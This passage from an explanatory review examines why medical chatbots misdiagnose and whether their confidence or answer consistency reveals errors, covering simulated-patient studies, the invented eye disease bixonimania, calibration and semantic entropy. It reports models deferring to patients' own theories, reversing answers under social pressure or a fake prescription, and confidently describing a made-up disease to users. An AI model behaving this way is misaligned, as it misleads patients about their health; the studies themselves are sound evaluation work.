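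Handing the decision to o1-mini recovered most of the lost accuracy for every model except GPT-4o. Much of this gain came from o1-mini being a stronger model, since it also raised the scores with neutral patients. Zuo and colleagues don't pursue a more revealing comparison, between o1-mini holding the conversation itself and o1-mini judging other models' conversations. The patient's theory lowered its score by 2.1 points in the first case and by between 5.5 and 14.8 points in the second. The simulated patients had the same instructions throughout, so the larger drop probably came from the other models' side of the conversation. They may have asked worse questions, or agreed with the patient in ways that misled o1-mini.

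These results come from a simulation with old models, in which the patients never gave up their theory. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the simulated patients' success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real people. The size of the effect in ordinary chats is therefore uncertain.

The weakness persists. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (October 2026) tested openly available models that answer questions about medical images. Social pressure alone could reverse their answers within three turns, and a crude fake prescription swayed some of the models.

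### The same illness in a patient's words

Patients also don't talk the way test cases are written. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a Gemini model retell each of 1,000 exam cases as a clinical note, as a patient's account full of worries about money and work, and as an account shaped by family, tradition and metaphor. A check confirmed that each retelling kept the original facts, and three physicians who reviewed 100 of the cases found nothing missing or changed.

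Twelve open models answered 63.5% of the questions correctly from the clinical notes, 54.6% from the patients' accounts about money and work, and 53.1% from those shaped by tradition. Every model did worse with the patients' accounts than with the notes.

In one case, a 53-year-old shopkeeper had become rude and forgetful and was struggling to find words. The right answer was Pick's disease, a dementia that affects behaviour and language. Given a clinical note recording that he had no hallucinations, 8 of 11 models answered correctly. In the version shaped by tradition, he said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, a poor fit because it typically causes the visual hallucinations he had denied.

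Singh and colleagues suggest that the models read the metaphor as a symptom. This can't be the whole explanation, because, again, 8 of 11 models chose Lewy body dementia when given the account about money and work, which used no such metaphor. In that account the shopkeeper said he "ain't seeing things", and the full original case followed his account word for word.

The original text had ended up in that version by accident, as it had in 83 other accounts about money and work. In those 84 cases the models had every sentence of the original, but they still scored 6.8 points lower than on the clinical notes. Missing facts can't explain that gap, although the 84 cases are not a random sample.

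As with the biased patients, a warning did little. Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking removed 14% of the gap, and adding step-by-step reasoning raised the reduction to 22%. Having the same model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical note, then answer from the note alone, worked better. For the 11 models that could do this, the gap shrank from 9.8 points to 4.7.

The rewriting has a serious flaw, because it can add details the patient never gave. About a third of the rewritten accounts gave an exact age that the patient had not stated, and between 19% and 29% contained an invented vital sign, test result or dose. A model that rewrote the man's story about his eye could similarly add "attacks lasting 40 minutes", a detail that notes about such headaches usually include, and that addition alone would make cluster headache fit.

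The study doesn't prove that the patients' way of speaking caused the errors. Their accounts were also more than twice as long as the clinical notes and often added details such as a home remedy, and the researchers generated them with a more random setting. The largest model had 24 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading systems, which may cope better.

### An eye disease that never existed

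A model also depends on its sources, which can be less reliable than any patient's account. In early 2024, a Swedish team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. The team claimed that blue light from screens caused the condition and that its symptoms were sore, itchy eyes and discoloured eyelids. They published two blog posts about it, and two papers on a preprint server, which hosts research that other scientists have not yet reviewed.

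They made the hoax easy to spot. As Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", his university did not exist, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. One paper stated that it was made up.

By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing the invented disease bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. A Slovak news report, ta3's *AI naletela na vymyslenú chorobu a rozdávala zdravotné rady* (2026), also names Perplexity. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named bixonimania,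 which is a weaker test than describing the symptoms.

When Osmanovic Thunström gave only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen. This order is sensible, and it shows how a chatbot can settle on an invented disease. Nothing in the conversation conflicted with bixonimania, because its inventors had chosen symptoms that many screen users have. Someone had to check whether the disease existed, because comparing the diagnosis with the patient's findings would not have exposed the error.

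People also failed to check, and a paper on dark skin around the eyes cited bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this citation in a reviewed journal made the chatbots more likely to treat bixonimania as real. The journal, *Cureus*, withdrew the paper in March 2026. *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026) gives the reason as three irrelevant references, one of them to "a fictitious disease". The paper's authors disagreed with the decision.

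The preprint server has removed both fake papers, and several chatbots corrected their answers after *Nature* described the experiment in April 2026. These corrections are weak evidence that the chatbots now judge sources better, because many online articles call bixonimania a hoax and a model can answer correctly by repeating them. Testing the chatbots on a newly invented disease would be fairer.

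### Would a doctor have asked?

The main reply to this view is that diagnosing from incomplete accounts is part of a doctor's daily work. Sumant Ranji, a physician who directs a centre for diagnostic excellence in San Francisco, makes this point about the Oxford study in UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, though he accepts that participants left things out and misread replies. The study's researchers largely agree, noting in the press release *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) that participants often didn't know what information the models needed. Patients can hardly be blamed for leaving out how long a pain has lasted if only a doctor would know that it matters.

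The same standard applies to a suggested diagnosis. If a patient with a long history of cluster headaches says the headaches are back, a careful doctor takes this as information about the past and still asks what is different this time. The doctors in Candeloro and colleagues' case did so and found the torn artery.

This reply is convincing about what a model should do, but less so about whether doctors would have done better, because none of these studies gave doctors the same messages. Doctors also make mistakes when patients say too little, as happened to the man whose cluster headache was first treated as sinusitis. And a model can ask questions only if its developers let it. Prompts such as BODHI's are meant to encourage it to ask.

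### Separating the two faults

The disagreement is partly about words, since either the message or the model can be blamed when a vague message causes an error that a better model would have avoided. But researchers can distinguish a fault of input from a fault of reasoning by giving a model several versions of one case and checking which of them produce the wrong label. For the man with the torn artery, the versions might be these.

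| What the model receives | What the answer "cluster headache" would suggest |
|---|---|
| Eye signs and pain, with no way to learn how long the pain has lasted | Missing input, though a firm answer is still overconfident |
| The same message from a patient who will answer questions | Failure to ask |
| Every finding, plus "my cluster headaches are back" | Deference to the patient, if the model gets the next version right |
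| Every finding, stated plainly | Failure to weigh the findings |

By this standard, the error on the first brain-bleed message was mainly a failure to ask. The errors with the biased patients and the retold cases show faulty reasoning, because the deciding facts were still there and only their presentation had changed. Missing input is therefore a smaller part of the problem than this view implies, at least in conversations where the patient could have answered a question.

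Comparing models with doctors would settle more. Doctors and current models could interview the same real patients, then diagnose from both sets of transcripts. If doctors did no better than models with the models' transcripts, but both did well with the doctors' transcripts, the main weakness would be the models' questions. If the models still chose the wrong label after reading the doctors' interviews, better information from patients would not be enough.

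## Does the model's own uncertainty reveal a wrong diagnosis?

A chatbot can give a wrong diagnosis because it misjudged a finding, failed to ask a question or deferred to the patient's own theory, and the patient usually can't tell which. Any of these errors would do less harm if the answer came with a sign of doubt. If models are usually less certain when they are wrong, a hospital could pass uncertain cases to a doctor, and a patient could get examined after receiving an uncertain answer.

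### Three signals and who can obtain them

The simplest signal is the model's stated confidence. After the model attributes the drooping eyelid to cluster headache, the user asks it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The model produces this number as it produces any other text, by predicting what comes next, so an answer of "90" may not come from any calculation about the patient.

Another signal is the probability the model assigns to its own words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, then picks one. Suppose that after "The cause is" it gives "cluster" a probability of 0.6 and "carotid" 0.3. If it picks "cluster", it may then give "headache" 0.98. The phrase "cluster headache" then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.98, or about 0.59. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the first word, and averaging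 the two probabilities (0.79) would partly hide it.

A third signal is how often the model repeats its answer when asked the same question again. Its answers can vary because it usually picks its tokens partly at random. A user can ask the question ten times, each time in a new chat so that earlier replies don't affect later ones, and count how many answers match.

| Signal | Patient with a chatbot | Hospital | Developer |
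|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Yes, by asking | Yes | Yes |
| Word probabilities | Not normally | Only if the provider supplies them or the hospital runs an open model | Yes |
| Agreement among answers | Yes, but tedious | Yes, at the cost of extra runs | Yes |

Hospitals can't rely on having access to a model's word probabilities. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues had to leave Claude and Gemini out of *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) because neither supplied these probabilities in 2024. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho requested them from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in September 2026 for *Jev in Medicine* (2026) and received incomplete data.

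### What a stated 90% is worth

In a large test of older models, stated confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 medical licensing exam questions and two GPT-4 rewordings of each, for a total of 1,965 versions. Each model chose one of four answers and gave its confidence in each option as percentages adding up to 100.

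A study of 12 language models reports that average confidence differed by only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points between right and wrong answers, although its averages imply 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B. GPT-4o averaged 64% when right and 59% when wrong. Four of the models were slightly more confident when wrong, and weaker models tended to state higher confidence than stronger ones. If GPT-4o's scores followed a bell curve, a gap of this size would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.60, not much better than the 0.50 expected from chance.

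A newer study, from June 2026, looks more encouraging. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues gave six models 2,000 exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they sent the question and answer back to the model and asked it to rate its certainty. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), they grouped the answers by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged these gaps, weighted by group size.

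Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 40 answers at 80% confidence, of which 70% are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
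| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The error also varied threefold between specialties, from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. A single figure for a model can therefore hide the specialties in which it is overconfident.

GPT-4o, the only model in both studies, had the worst calibration of the six, so newer models seem better at matching their average confidence to their accuracy. But a well-calibrated model's confidence may still not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. For this reason, *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), a test of open models on Spain's exam for trainee specialists, reports both ECE, which measures calibration, and AUROC, which measures this separation.

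A model's stated confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. When GPT-4o had to divide 100% among the options, its average confidence was 11 percentage points below its accuracy. But in *When Confidence Fails* (2026), GPT-4o was overconfident, and its confidence hardly changed as the questions became more ambiguous. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident in the same test.

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho provide the most recent direct evidence on whether a model's stated confidence identifies its errors. They gave GPT-6 Sol 915 difficult diagnostic cases with four options each and had it state a probability for every option. It got 82.4% right, with an ECE of 0.084 and an AUROC of 0.768. It gave 71% of its answers at least 90% confidence, and 91% of those were right. These figures imply that about 39% of the remaining answers were wrong, so a hospital could reasonably send those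 cases to a doctor. But about 58 of the model's 161 errors had at least 90% confidence, so this check would miss more than a third of them.

GPT-6 Sol made 237 errors on 1,373 exam questions, and it was at least 90% confident in 180 of them. Its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80, and the most confident half of its answers was 94% right. But most of that separation depended on differences between 90% and 100%, which a patient would hardly notice. About three quarters of the errors came on questions whose right answer was "none of the above" or "I don't know". This fits the view that models answer when they should say they cannot tell, and suggests that they do so confidently.

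The same study tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that assigns probabilities to options instead of writing text. Its developers trained it to make those probabilities match how often it is right. Jev was better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol on the exam questions (0.063 against 0.146), but its AUROC on the difficult cases was only 0.645. Training for calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's probabilities will distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones on harder diagnostic cases.

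### Missing findings and conflicting ones

A model's confidence can help catch a poorly fitting diagnosis if it falls when findings conflict. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) tested whether it does, using 45 invented cases of memory and thinking problems, each presented in three ways. The model had to decide whether the cause was Alzheimer-type disease or depression. Some cases were clear, some lacked important information, and some included findings that supported both diagnoses.

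Missing information lowered the stated confidence of the main model, GPT-4.1-nano, by about 5 points, but conflicting information had almost no effect. In the hardest conflicting cases, where the evidence moderately favoured Alzheimer-type disease, the model was right in 4 of 9 attempts, but its confidence averaged 73%. Its AUROC was high over all the cases, about 0.87, because most cases were easier and it gave its few errors lower confidence than most of its right answers.

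A model that behaved this way with the torn artery would become less sure if it didn't know how long the pain had lasted, but not if it knew that the pain had lasted three days. Detecting a poor fit requires the opposite. This evidence is limited, though, because the nine attempts came from only three cases and GPT-4.1-nano is a small model. On the same cases, GPT-5 reached an AUROC of 0.919, and GPT-5.5 made no errors, so there was no way to test whether its confidence could detect them.

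### The probability of a word and the probability of a disease

Word probabilities have distinguished right from wrong answers better than stated confidence on multiple-choice exams. Bentegeac and colleagues gave nine models 2,522 US licensing questions and recorded both the confidence each model stated and the probability of the letter it chose. The AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and from 0.71 to 0.87 for the letter's probability. GPT-4o scored highest on both.

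These probabilities are still hard to interpret as percentages. The best cut-off for GPT-4o rounded to 100%, and 98% of answers above it were right, compared with 66% below it. A doctor who saw "99%" next to a diagnosis would probably not guess that it belonged to the less accurate group. A hospital would have to find the right cut-off from its own cases, and do so again when the provider changed the model.

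The figures also apply only to single-letter answers. In free text, a model can write "cluster headache", "an attack of cluster headache" or "headache of the cluster type", and each wording takes a share of the probability, so a low figure may mean only that the model could word the same answer in several ways. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* scored free-text diagnoses by conditional perplexity, which is calculated from word probabilities, and reached an AUROC of 0.67.

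Even without this problem, a word's probability reflects how often the model would write it, not how likely the disease is. A model that gives "cluster" a probability of 0.6 would write that word in about six of ten replies, but the share of such patients who have cluster headaches could be higher or lower.

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, using the records of 660 hospital patients. They turned vital signs and blood results into text and asked two open models whether each patient had sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure. AUROC here measured how well the probabilities separated patients with a disease from those without it. It averaged 0.50 for word probabilities and 0.51 for stated confidence, which is no better than chance. The word probabilities also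 barely varied between patients, ranging from 0.323 to 0.337.

The models' internal numbers still contained useful information. Gao and colleagues trained a simple statistical program on them, and it detected sepsis almost as well as a program trained directly on the patients' data. A developer or a hospital running an open model could use this method, but a patient could not. Both models were old, and rows of laboratory values are unlike the text of an exam question, so current models might do better.

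### Comparing the three signals

In 2024, researchers compared all three signals on the same open-ended questions about diagnosis and treatment, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The questions came from US licensing exams, difficult journal cases and a set inspired by hospital practice. To measure agreement, the researchers asked each question 15 times. They then either had GPT-4 count the answers that matched the most common one, or used software that turns sentences into lists of numbers to measure how similar the answers were.

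| Signal | AUROC for diagnosis | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Often below 0.7 | Overconfident |
| Word probabilities | Often below 0.7 | Fairly good in the one model that passed 0.7 |
| Agreement, counted by GPT-4 | 0.66–0.74 | Best of the agreement measures |
| Agreement, by sentence similarity | 0.68–0.79 | Poor, with scores bunched between 0.8 and 1 |

Agreement was the best signal overall, but stated confidence did better for Llama 3's diagnoses. Most signals were worse at detecting wrong treatments than wrong diagnoses, perhaps because several treatments can be partly right.

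All four models are now obsolete, but the comparison is still useful because patients also ask open-ended questions. Word probabilities did much worse here than in Bentegeac and colleagues' test, probably in part because the models had to write out their answers instead of picking a letter. A hospital that chose its warning signal from multiple-choice exam results might therefore choose the wrong one.

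Agreement between a model's repeated answers is a less reliable sign of correctness when a question suggests a familiar but wrong answer, because the model tends to make the same mistake each time. Kim and colleagues estimated confidence from repeated answers on M-ARC, a set of questions written so that the habitual answer is wrong, and found that o1, Gemini and DeepSeek were overconfident.

### Semantic entropy

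Counting the most common answer ignores how the other answers are spread. Semantic entropy takes the whole spread into account. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe three steps. They ask the model the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy of the groups:

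H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, and ln is the natural logarithm, so the result is in nats. The main version weights each answer by its word probabilities. A simpler version works about as well and only counts answers, so anyone who can repeat a question can use it.

Suppose a chatbot receives the history of the man with the torn artery ten times and names the cause of his Horner syndrome each time.

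| Cause named | Answers | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster headache | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Carotid dissection | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Lung tumour | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| **Total** | **10** | **1** | **0.90** |

The entropy is 0.90 nats. It would be 0 if all ten answers were the same and 2.30 if all ten were different. If the model gave cluster headache six times and four other diagnoses once each, the top answer would still have a 60% share, but the entropy would rise to 1.23.

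With an entropy of 0.90 nats, a hospital might have a doctor review the case, and the doctor would see that three of the ten answers were dissection. But the entropy is 0.33 nats whether nine answers are cluster headache and one is dissection, or the reverse, so it can't be used to distinguish the dangerous split from the correct one.

Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. A similar measure without the grouping reached 0.69. The tests used early open models and questions on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and arithmetic. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one run to the next. They state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception in training.

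Ten answers may also be too few. If a model names carotid dissection in 5% of its replies, ten replies will all omit it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of such methods, cites evidence that the usual estimates of semantic entropy are too low, and a way to correct them.

### Which answers count as the same

The result depends on how the answers are grouped. Farquhar and colleagues grouped two answers only if each implied the other, as judged by GPT-3.5. Under this rule, "carotid dissection" and "a tear in the lining of the carotid artery" go in the same group. "Horner syndrome due to cluster headache" and "Horner syndrome" go in separate groups, because the second doesn't imply the first. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* applies the same rule to questions about medical images,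 with 15 answers per question, and uses the model that gave the answers to decide which of them match.

A looser rule for grouping answers can hide the error completely. Suppose the ten answers are again split six, three and one, but each begins with "Horner syndrome due to". A program that groups them by syndrome puts all ten together and calculates an entropy of 0, although the answers differed on whether the man had a torn artery. This is the same mistake as giving a diagnosis full marks because it contains the words "Horner syndrome".

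A rule for grouping answers can also be too strict. If five answers are "carotid dissection" and five are "Horner syndrome due to carotid dissection", the two-way test may separate them and give an entropy of 0.69 nats, even though all ten name the same cause. In a similar example from Farquhar and colleagues, their method separated answers with an exact date from one with only the year and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

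Medical versions don't fully solve this. *Calibrated?* (2026) instructs the grouping model to combine answers that express the same core clinical idea, even if one gives more detail, and to separate different diagnoses. If two answers attribute Horner syndrome to different causes, either instruction could apply, and the paper accepts that several groupings of the same answers may be valid.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes kernel language entropy, which scores how similar each pair of answers is instead of sorting the answers into strict groups. Two causes of Horner syndrome could then count as related but not the same. For a case like this, though, it may be simpler to ask the model only for the cause and group the answers by that.

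### From one diagnosis to a list

Doctors want a list of possible diagnoses, so researchers have tried to adapt semantic entropy to lists. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first asks a simulated patient about eight features of the main symptom, including how long it has lasted. The system then runs a Llama 3.1 model five times, and each run produces a list of diagnoses. It pools the diagnoses, groups those that imply each other, and divides the entropy across the groups by the maximum possible for that number of groups, which gives a score from 0 to 1. It flags any case above 0.5 for closer review.

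The average score over 150 cases was 0.93, so the system would probably flag most patients. This is partly because the formula treats a list of several possible diagnoses as a sign of disagreement, although keeping several possibilities open is good practice. If all five runs list cluster headache, carotid dissection and lung tumour, they agree perfectly, but the pool contains three groups of equal size, so the score is 1, the highest possible. Comparing whole lists, or only the first diagnosis in each, would avoid this problem.

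Srivastava and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 38% for a basic system to 49% for the full one. This is weak evidence that measuring uncertainty helped, because an answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis appeared in any of a system's lists, and the full system had five lists while the basic system had one. With the eight questions but only one list, accuracy was 33%. More complete histories were weakly correlated with lower entropy (−0.18).

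### The same question 500 times

With only five or ten runs, a model may repeat the same answer by chance. Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, repeated two questions 500 times on each of five models. Each question came from a synthetic patient record from which the researchers had removed some symptoms. One patient had acute viral pharyngitis, a throat infection, and the other had ischemic heart disease, in which the heart gets too little blood. The table shows the results when the models answered directly. Its entropies are in bits (1 bit is 0.69 nats) and count every differently worded diagnosis as a separate answer.

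| Model | Throat case: different answers | Entropy | Heart case: different answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 1.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 0.05 | 15 | 1.97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 1.53 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Mistral Large | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.34 |

The entropy again depended heavily on how the researchers grouped the diagnoses. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to rephrase the throat question before answering, it gave 11 different diagnoses, with an entropy of 2.09 bits. The entropy fell to 0 after the researchers grouped these into broad clinical categories.

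Abbasian and colleagues also tested a system that asks the patient about missing symptoms before the model answers. The answers then varied much less, and the most common one was correct for both patients in all five models. The improvement in accuracy is convincing because it also appeared in a separate test on 1,034 cases. The fall in entropy is less convincing because the researchers ran the questioning once and repeated only the final answer, which left less room for the runs to differ.

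Two questions are too few to show how often models give stable wrong answers, but the throat case shows that current models can. Several of the setups without follow-up questions wrongly answered "acute tonsillitis" all 500 times, giving an entropy of zero. More runs probably wouldn't have raised a warning. Abbasian and colleagues conclude that "low entropy alone did not imply correctness".

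## When every sample gives the same wrong diagnosis

A unanimous error is the same wrong answer on every repeated sample. Five hundred identical answers of "acute tonsillitis" are an extreme example. Repeated sampling can reveal a model's uncertainty only if some of the answers differ. If a model names cluster headache in 60% of its replies, the chance that eight replies all name it is less than 2% (0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017), so at least one will nearly always differ. At 90%, the chance is 43%, and at 99% it is 92%.

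Errors involving well-known labels are especially hard to detect because the model may have learned one very strong association. A headache with a drooping eyelid and a small pupil is a textbook description of cluster headache, and a model trained on many copies of that description may repeat the label in every sample. The paired cases of Chen and colleagues fit this explanation. Models kept the old diagnosis especially often in diseases such as pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, whose symptoms overlap with common conditions such as flu and anxiety.

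### Eight answers, one mistake

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measures how often every sample gives the same wrong answer in a system that answers medical exam questions by consensus. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answers each question eight times and gives its reasons. If the answers differ, the system searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed point, and the model answers eight more times. This repeats until all eight answers agree or eight rounds have passed.

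| Question set | All eight agreed in the first round | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA, expert-level questions | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, 100 of the 746 unanimous answers were wrong. The system's overall accuracy on the expert-level questions was close to guessing, so the 79% mainly shows that a model's samples can all agree even when the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

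Immediate agreement was still more reliable than late agreement. When the eight answers converged only in the fourth round, the agreed answer was wrong 58.2% of the time. But in the immediately unanimous group, all eight answers agree on every question, so neither a vote count nor semantic entropy can separate the 100 wrong answers from the 646 right ones. Wang and colleagues therefore tried two other checks on this group.

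### Whether the reasons support one another

Eight people who know an answer should give much the same reason for it, so differing reasons may be a sign that they share a mistake and each had to invent one. Wang and colleagues apply this idea by comparing the concluding sentences of the eight explanations in all 28 possible pairs. For each pair, a separate language program estimates how strongly each conclusion implies the other, and the lower of the two estimates is the pair's score. The question's score is the average over all pairs.

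Suppose one run concludes that the pain behind the man's eye points to cluster headache, and another concludes that his small pupil points to it. Neither conclusion implies the other, so the pair scores low even though both runs give the same diagnosis.

This check was only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA and 0.613 on the MMLU-Pro questions. One probable reason is that the concluding sentences often just restate the chosen option. In the paper's example, the extracted sentence states that option C is the most accurate description, with little explanation of why.

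The underlying idea is also doubtful, because samples that share a misconception can also share the reasoning behind it. In another of the paper's examples, a patient who has been in hospital for a week after a stroke develops a fever, a cough and a new shadow on the lung. All eight answers gave the cause as *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, the usual cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital, and all eight relied on the same familiar pattern. None took into account the week in hospital, which made *Staphylococcus aureus* the right answer. Eight runs could likewise all give the reason that a one-sided headache with these eye signs is typical of cluster headache.

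A model can repeatedly give the right answer but list different reasons for it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 MedQA questions ten times each. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, was right 87% of the time and gave very consistent answers, but its lists of key factors overlapped by only 7% on average between two runs. Some of the mismatch may come from different wording for the same factor.

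### Asking again with counter-evidence

The other check challenges the answer, as one member of Microsoft's AI panel does with the leading diagnosis. The model first writes two to four search queries for evidence against its unanimous answer. The system retrieves up to eight documents, and the model answers eight more times with them in the prompt. The prompt presents them as a devil's advocate's objections but includes an instruction to change the answer only if the evidence warrants it. An answer "flips" if it no longer has a majority.

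In the pneumonia case, the model searched for the usual causes of pneumonia caught in hospital after a stroke. All eight new answers then named *Staphylococcus aureus*. The question already contained the decisive fact, and the search drew attention back to it.

When challenged, models changed 14.0–26.5% of their wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of their right ones across MedQA, MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA. A tendency to give in when someone doubts them could explain this difference, so Wang and colleagues repeated the MedQA test with parts of the challenge removed.

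| What the model received | Wrong answers that flipped | Right answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate and counter-evidence | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Counter-evidence with a neutral instruction | 12.0% | 3.6% |
| Devil's advocate and unrelated documents | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Devil's advocate and no documents | 0% | 0% |

This is convincing evidence that the content of the documents caused most of the flips. Other models may change their answers more easily. Llama 3.1 8B changed up to 54.2% of its wrong answers, but also up to 28.3% of its right ones.

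The flip rates are less useful than they seem, because right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones. The table shows the MedQA rates applied to 1,000 unanimous answers.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 134 | 866 | 1,000 |
| Flipped | 19 | 36 | 55 |
| Survived | 115 | 830 | 945 |

About 115 of the 134 errors remain, and the error rate among the remaining answers is 12.2%, barely lower than the original 13.4%. Even with the most favourable rates from any of the three question sets, 26.5% and 3.3%, about 98 errors would remain.

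When an answer flips, the system should therefore send the case to a doctor rather than replace the answer. Adopting the new answers would correct at most 19 errors and introduce 36. A doctor who reviewed the 55 flipped cases would find an error in about one in three, compared with one in seven or eight among unanimous answers overall.

### Certifying when to answer

Wang and colleagues combine the share of the eight new answers that keep the original diagnosis with the score for the reasons, and their system answers only if the result is above a cut-off. This combined score had an AUROC of 0.685 on MedQA's unanimous answers. The model's word probabilities alone did almost as well, at 0.680, without a search or a second set of answers. Adding them to the combined score raised the AUROC to 0.730, so a hospital that can obtain these probabilities should probably use them too.

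To choose the cut-off, someone first decides what share of the system's answers may be wrong, for example 15%. The system then takes a set of calibration questions with known answers, ranks them by score, and tries 20 cut-offs, from answering only the top 5% to answering all of them. For each one, it counts the errors above the cut-off and calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were 15%. A cut-off passes only if that probability is very small, and the system uses the passing cut-off that lets it answer most often.

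The standard is strict because testing many cut-offs makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by chance. Wang and colleagues allow a 5% chance of certifying at least one bad cut-off. They divide this among 40 tests, 20 for the unanimous questions and 20 for those on which the answers agreed only later, leaving 0.125% for each. If 200 calibration questions lie above a cut-off, it passes with up to 15 errors and fails with 16, even though 16 errors are only 8%.

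The procedure is guaranteed, with at least 95% probability, to pick cut-offs at which no more than 15% of the answered questions are wrong in the long run. This guarantee covers the answers as a group, not the risk for any one patient. It also depends on the calibration questions and the later ones being independent draws from the same mix of cases, so a hospital would have to calibrate on its own patients and recalibrate when its mix of patients changed.

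On MedQA, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. Per 1,000 unanimous questions, that is about 553 answers with 50 errors. The other 447 questions would go to a doctor, and the withheld answers to them include about 84 errors and 363 right answers. Withholding 447 answers at random would have removed about 60 errors, so using the scores removed only about 24 more.

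The 15% limit was also easy to meet, since only 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong to begin with. The system withheld so many mainly because it had too few calibration questions to show that answering more would keep errors within the limit. With 875 calibration questions, it answered 89% of the unanimous questions under the same limit. It could also meet a 10% limit for the first time, but then it answered only 22% of the unanimous questions, and 6.5% of those answers were wrong. If an error rate of 10% or 15% is too high when a patient may have a torn artery, most unanimous cases would still need a doctor.

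The average error rate can also be within the limit while the rate in one specialty is above it. In emergency medicine, 26.2% of the unanimous answers were wrong, and the error rate among answered questions was 19.1%, above the limit. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which covers all specialties together, and the emergency medicine result is based on only 42 questions. Even so, an emergency department should calibrate on its own cases.

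### Larger models and second opinions

Wang and colleagues tested three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems have, and used only multiple-choice questions. They have not shown that either check works when a model writes out a diagnosis instead of choosing one from a list.

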